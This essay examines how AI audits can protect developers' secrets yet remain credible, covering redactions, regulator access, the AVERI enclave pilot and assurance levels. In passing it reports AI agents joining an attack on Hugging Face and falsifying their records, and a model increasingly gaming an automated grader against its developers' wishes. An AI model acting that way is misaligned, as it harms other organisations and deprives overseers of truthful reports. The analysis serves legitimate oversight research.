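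Reuters also reported that the companies were considering having employees observe embedded evaluators at work. This could prevent leaks, but it might also discourage staff from telling the evaluators about problems, which would limit the evidence they see.

### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Developers have real secrets to protect. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders with only ordinary access to models worked out some of their technical characteristics, extracted training data, or trained cheaper models to imitate them. An evaluator with deeper access could extract more, and a rival might hire that evaluator the following year. Raw reasoning is especially useful for imitating a model, so OpenAI's reluctance to publish it is understandable. But a cap of thirty short passages is crude protection. Seventy more would hardly have been enough to train a competitor's model,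 and OpenAI could have removed any passage that revealed a training method.

The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to keep some findings from the public. If an auditor finds a way past a model's safeguards against biological weapons, publishing the method before the developer fixes the flaw could help someone build such a weapon. The same applies to security holes in other companies' systems. Wijk and colleagues left out some of the search terms OpenAI had used to select transcripts because those terms named outside services not yet publicly linked to the incident. The omission may have protected those services, but it also kept readers from learning which other companies the agents had mentioned.

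Customer privacy is the best reason to limit what the auditor sees, as well as what it publishes. People tell chatbots about their health and their employers' plans, and they have not agreed to let an outside researcher read those conversations. But without customer data, an auditor can test whether a safeguard works in an experiment but can't establish how often real users get past it.

None of these reasons easily justifies limiting the questions. An auditor could examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and publish only a conclusion, which would reveal nothing a competitor could copy. There may be practical reasons for a narrow scope. OpenAI was still investigating the incident, and three people could not have assessed its whole security programme in six days. But those are reasons to postpone a question, and the parties did not announce a later investigation of the safeguards.

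It is hard for outsiders to tell when a company uses confidentiality to avoid embarrassment. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's own report on the incident omitted the exact prompt it had given the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which companies can use unchanged or adapt. A standard prompt would have left OpenAI little to protect, but any changes it made might have been a trade secret or might have encouraged the agents to misbehave. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about the prompt. The outside investigators did not publish it either, but they reported that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified weakness, which makes it less likely that the prompt encouraged misbehavior.

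OpenAI let the investigators publish some findings that made it look bad, including that hundreds of its agents had joined the attack and that many had falsified their records. Forlini also reports that OpenAI admitted in its own account that it did not learn of the breach for a week and that its monitoring had failed. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not redact the outside report mainly to save face, but it is not strong evidence, because a company that had hidden something worse would look the same.

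Apollo's terms with OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, ban redacting findings merely because they are unfavourable. Such a ban would deal with the clearest abuses, but not with cases where a company's legitimate secret is also the evidence an auditor needs. Someone who knows of the labs' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions. How a developer trained a model is among its most valuable secrets, and may also best explain why the model attacked another company. If the developer removes this information, the public learns equally little whether it acted in good faith or to hide a mistake.

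## Can an audit protect secrets and still be believed?

An audit can protect most of a developer's secrets and still be credible, but only if someone the developer doesn't control sees what the public can't. Redaction rules can ensure that readers see where a report has gaps, and giving a regulator the full copy would let officials act on the hidden parts. In 2026, secure hardware let AVERI, a non-profit research institute, test a Google model without seeing its weights or showing Google the questions. AVERI still had to trust Google on several technical points, and it published no score. Researchers have outlined audits that could withstand deception, but these were not feasible in January 2026 and probably still aren't.

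### What a developer may remove

A closed list limits the reasons for which a developer may redact a report. The list in Illinois includes trade secrets and national security but not embarrassment. Readers still have to trust whoever decides that a passage fits a listed reason, which in Illinois is the developer.

The label on a redaction can be imprecise even when the company cooperates. Anthropic redacted five passages from its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and gave a reason for each in a footnote. METR read the full text and checked these reasons in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Four of the footnotes cited intellectual property. METR considered the labels appropriate, but noted that one of these four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity is a much broader category, and it includes bad safety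 results.

METR also asked whether each redaction fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether it affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It concluded that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. Readers can't check this judgement, but the people who made it had read the passages and don't work for Anthropic.

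Redaction rules don't cover facts that a company never put in its report. Anthropic told METR privately that an automated scan of its training environments for any that rewarded power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff had checked those environments only briefly by hand. Anthropic also said that an experiment on whether the model could secretly complete suspicious tasks had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults. The public knows about both problems because METR mentioned them in its review. A closed list therefore protects readers better when it applies to a report that the auditor wrote, because the auditor chose what to include.

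### Statements and disputes

An auditor can also state whether the redactions affect its conclusions. METR's report on four developers states at the start that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack made a similar statement. This lets a developer keep any secret that the conclusions don't depend on, and readers have to trust only the auditor's honesty and judgement. But that judgement can be lenient. METR acknowledged that companies had removed, without any note in the text, "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims.

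Such a statement covers only the questions the auditor set out to answer. The report on four developers was about rogue AI agents, so an insurer worried about leaks of customer data would learn little from the assurance that nothing important to METR's conclusions was missing. An auditor could also narrow a conclusion until the redacted material no longer mattered to it, and then truthfully say that nothing important to the conclusion was missing.

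If the auditor thinks a redaction hides something important, it needs the right to say so publicly. The developer can then keep the passage secret, but its reputation will suffer somewhat. An auditor that depends on developers' invitations may rarely use this right, and METR says it had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes to an arbitrator or, eventually, to a body that sets auditing standards. Readers would then have to trust the arbitrator or standards body, which would have less reason than the auditor to please the company but would need to be able to read the disputed passage.

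Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have counted against the company. Under a milder rule, financial auditors who can't get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Either rule lets a company keep its secret but stops it from getting a clean report by withholding evidence.

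### A full copy for the regulator

Brundage and colleagues propose that the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators receive the full audit report. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version, and the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Giving the board the full report helps if directors didn't know about a problem, but they may share the managers' wish to release the product. A regulator is more likely to object to the release.

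American bank examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5 and write a detailed, confidential report for the regulator and the bank's directors. The bank may not publish its rating, even a good one. This secrecy encourages managers to be frank with examiners and stops a poor rating from starting a bank run. The public does see formal enforcement orders and the results of regular stress tests of the largest banks.

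This arrangement requires the public to trust the regulator instead of the bank. The Federal Reserve's own review found that when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. Depositors learned this only after the failure. Officials had known about many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them in time, and outsiders, who had never seen the findings, could not press officials to act on them.

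In Illinois, by contrast, the state will get the same redacted copy of an AI audit as the public, so possibly nobody outside the developer and its auditor will see the full report. Giving officials the full version would clearly be better. AI developers also have a weaker case than banks for keeping the conclusions from the public, because bad findings can't set off a run by depositors. Publishing the auditor's overall conclusion and a list of unresolved faults would probably do little harm, as long as the list didn't help attackers.

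Every additional copy of a secret can also leak. METR's *Updates* page describes two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A developer would have much more to lose if an auditor held a copy of its best model, so some researchers have looked for ways to test a model without handing over a copy.

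### The AVERI pilot

Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because a model trained on them, even by accident, may score well only because it has seen them before. Yet evaluators usually have to send their questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods do too little to protect this information. The developer could instead hand over the model's weights, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

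The paper describes AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model about a year old. AVERI used questions meant to draw out harmful answers about subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. The test ran in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

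Before uploading any secrets, each side uses hardware attestation to check what software the enclave is running. The chip uses secret numbers built in by its manufacturer to sign a digital fingerprint of that software. Changing a single line of the program changes the fingerprint, so either side can refuse to continue if the fingerprint is wrong.

The developer then uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and any code for testing, all in encrypted form. The enclave runs nothing until each side has approved the other's code. A company may hide code that contains trade secrets, but only if an automatic check confirms that the hidden code uses no functions outside an approved list. None of the functions on that list can send data out of the enclave.

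The two sides also agree in advance who will receive the results. In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software.

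### What AVERI had to take on trust

The protection was weaker in practice than designed. Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary parts, and rewriting them with publicly available functions would have been too much work for the pilot. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. Google told AVERI this in advance, and AVERI accepted it.

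AVERI also had to trust Google about the enclave itself. Ideally, an outsider could rebuild the enclave's software from its public source code and get the same fingerprint. That was impossible for the operating system, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

These weaknesses matter more because Google also owned the computers. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the company that runs the machine doesn't conspire with the chip manufacturer. That assumption is reasonable when an outsider with no interest in the test owns the machine, but Google was the company under test. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." Trask and colleagues' account supports the weaker claim that Google would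 have had to cheat deliberately to see them. This is still an improvement, since accidental leaks into training data are probably more common than deliberate theft.

The public learned how the test worked but not the model's results. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI took no payment for the work and gave Google a confidential report with mostly qualitative findings and some small-scale measurements. It was technically possible to publish a single overall score without revealing the weights or the questions. Readers would still have had to trust AVERI's choice of questions and its grading, unless a second evaluator repeated the grading.

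The secrecy also makes faults harder to repair. OpenAI could quickly fix the weaknesses that government testers found because the testers had described them in detail. If an evaluator keeps its questions secret, the developer may learn that its model fails on cyberattacks without seeing an example. So the method is better suited to measuring a model than to improving it, unless the evaluator discloses some of its questions.

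### Could it work for larger models?

The pilot was a large step beyond OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used an old public model and five rows of public data. Trask and colleagues cite measurements showing that enclaves slow computing by less than 5%, and consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle now. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one specialised chip, while the largest models need many chips working together.

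AVERI also saw only the model's answers, as an ordinary customer would, and the experiments on model access suggest that some kinds of audit need more. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test of deeper access by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. Pour Demain ran a model with about 744 billion parameters across eight chips in an enclave and recorded the model's internal activity. This took 33% to 38% longer than the same work outside the enclave, mostly because the recording tool forced the model to run inefficiently.

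McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave, so they have a commercial interest. The model's weights were already public, so the test shows that the method can handle a large model, but not that a developer would trust it with a valuable one. An auditor who records enough of a model's internal activity might learn how it works, so Pour Demain's design also restricts and monitors what the auditor can take out.

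### Four levels of assurance

Because no audit can check everything, readers need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit report state one of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company says. Only the highest level is meant to be reliable even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor.

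| Level | Length | Main evidence | What the auditor could miss | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system from outside; company statements taken largely at face value | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months | Partial access to models' inner workings; repeats of some company tests; internal records and interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
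| 3: high | Several years | Full access to models, records and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Hardware attestation; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Completely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

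A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 4 auditor could tell whether a company had kept to agreed limits, even if the company had tried to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control, and think it might one day help to verify an agreement between the United States and China. The methods would include destroying sample chips to look for tampering, and paying employees who report hidden computing.

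The paper roughly estimates that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4. It recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. As of January 2026, it considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

Later work suggests that much of level 2 is now possible at a willing company. METR's November study of Anthropic drew on interviews and internal records typical of level 2. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR wrote that deeper access had let it limit its estimate of the risk at four companies without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. But an audit with these features doesn't fully reach level 2 unless the auditors also check that the models they examine are the ones in use and repeat a sample of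 the company's own tests.

Level 3 still looks some way off. It requires several years of work and the ability to examine almost everything the company does. METR's embedded team has worked at Anthropic only since October, and it still can't examine some subjects. The AVERI pilot used hardware attestation, one of the methods for level 4, but only to test a single small model from outside. Proving that one test ran correctly is much easier than checking everything a company does.

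### The wrong model, date or question

Hardware can prove that a certain program ran, but not that the auditor tested the right model. A developer may have dozens of versions, including internal ones with broader permissions and others made for particular customers. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype meant to let users verify that they are talking to a compliant model. This would help show that a product uses the model that was tested, but it would reveal nothing about a more dangerous model that only the company's staff can use.

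The date of a test can matter as much. MINT Research describes an experiment in which Apollo Research took versions of an OpenAI model from different points in one training run and trained them further. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version did what an automated grader would reward, against its developers' wishes, 40% of the time, while a later version did so 87% of the time. An auditor who tested only the earlier version could have proved the 40% result perfectly and still badly misjudged the final model.

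Testing only the finished model can miss a problem that was visible earlier, because training may have taught the model to hide it. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR therefore asks assessors to consider whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. An enclave could help assessors examine older versions confidentially, but only if the developer had kept them and agreed to provide them.

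A test can also establish only what its questions cover. AVERI's questions could show whether Gemini gives harmful answers on request, but not whether a model would sabotage its developer's research or whether managers would delay a release after a bad result. Records of decisions and interviews with staff would be better evidence of what managers would do, though a chip cannot certify that an employee's account is complete.

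Brundage and colleagues suggest checking for systems the auditor hasn't seen by tracking how a company uses its computing power. If the systems the auditor examined account for only 70% of the total, something else used the other 30%. This check is technically difficult, and the auditor would need reliable records of the total and the authority to ask what the rest was for.
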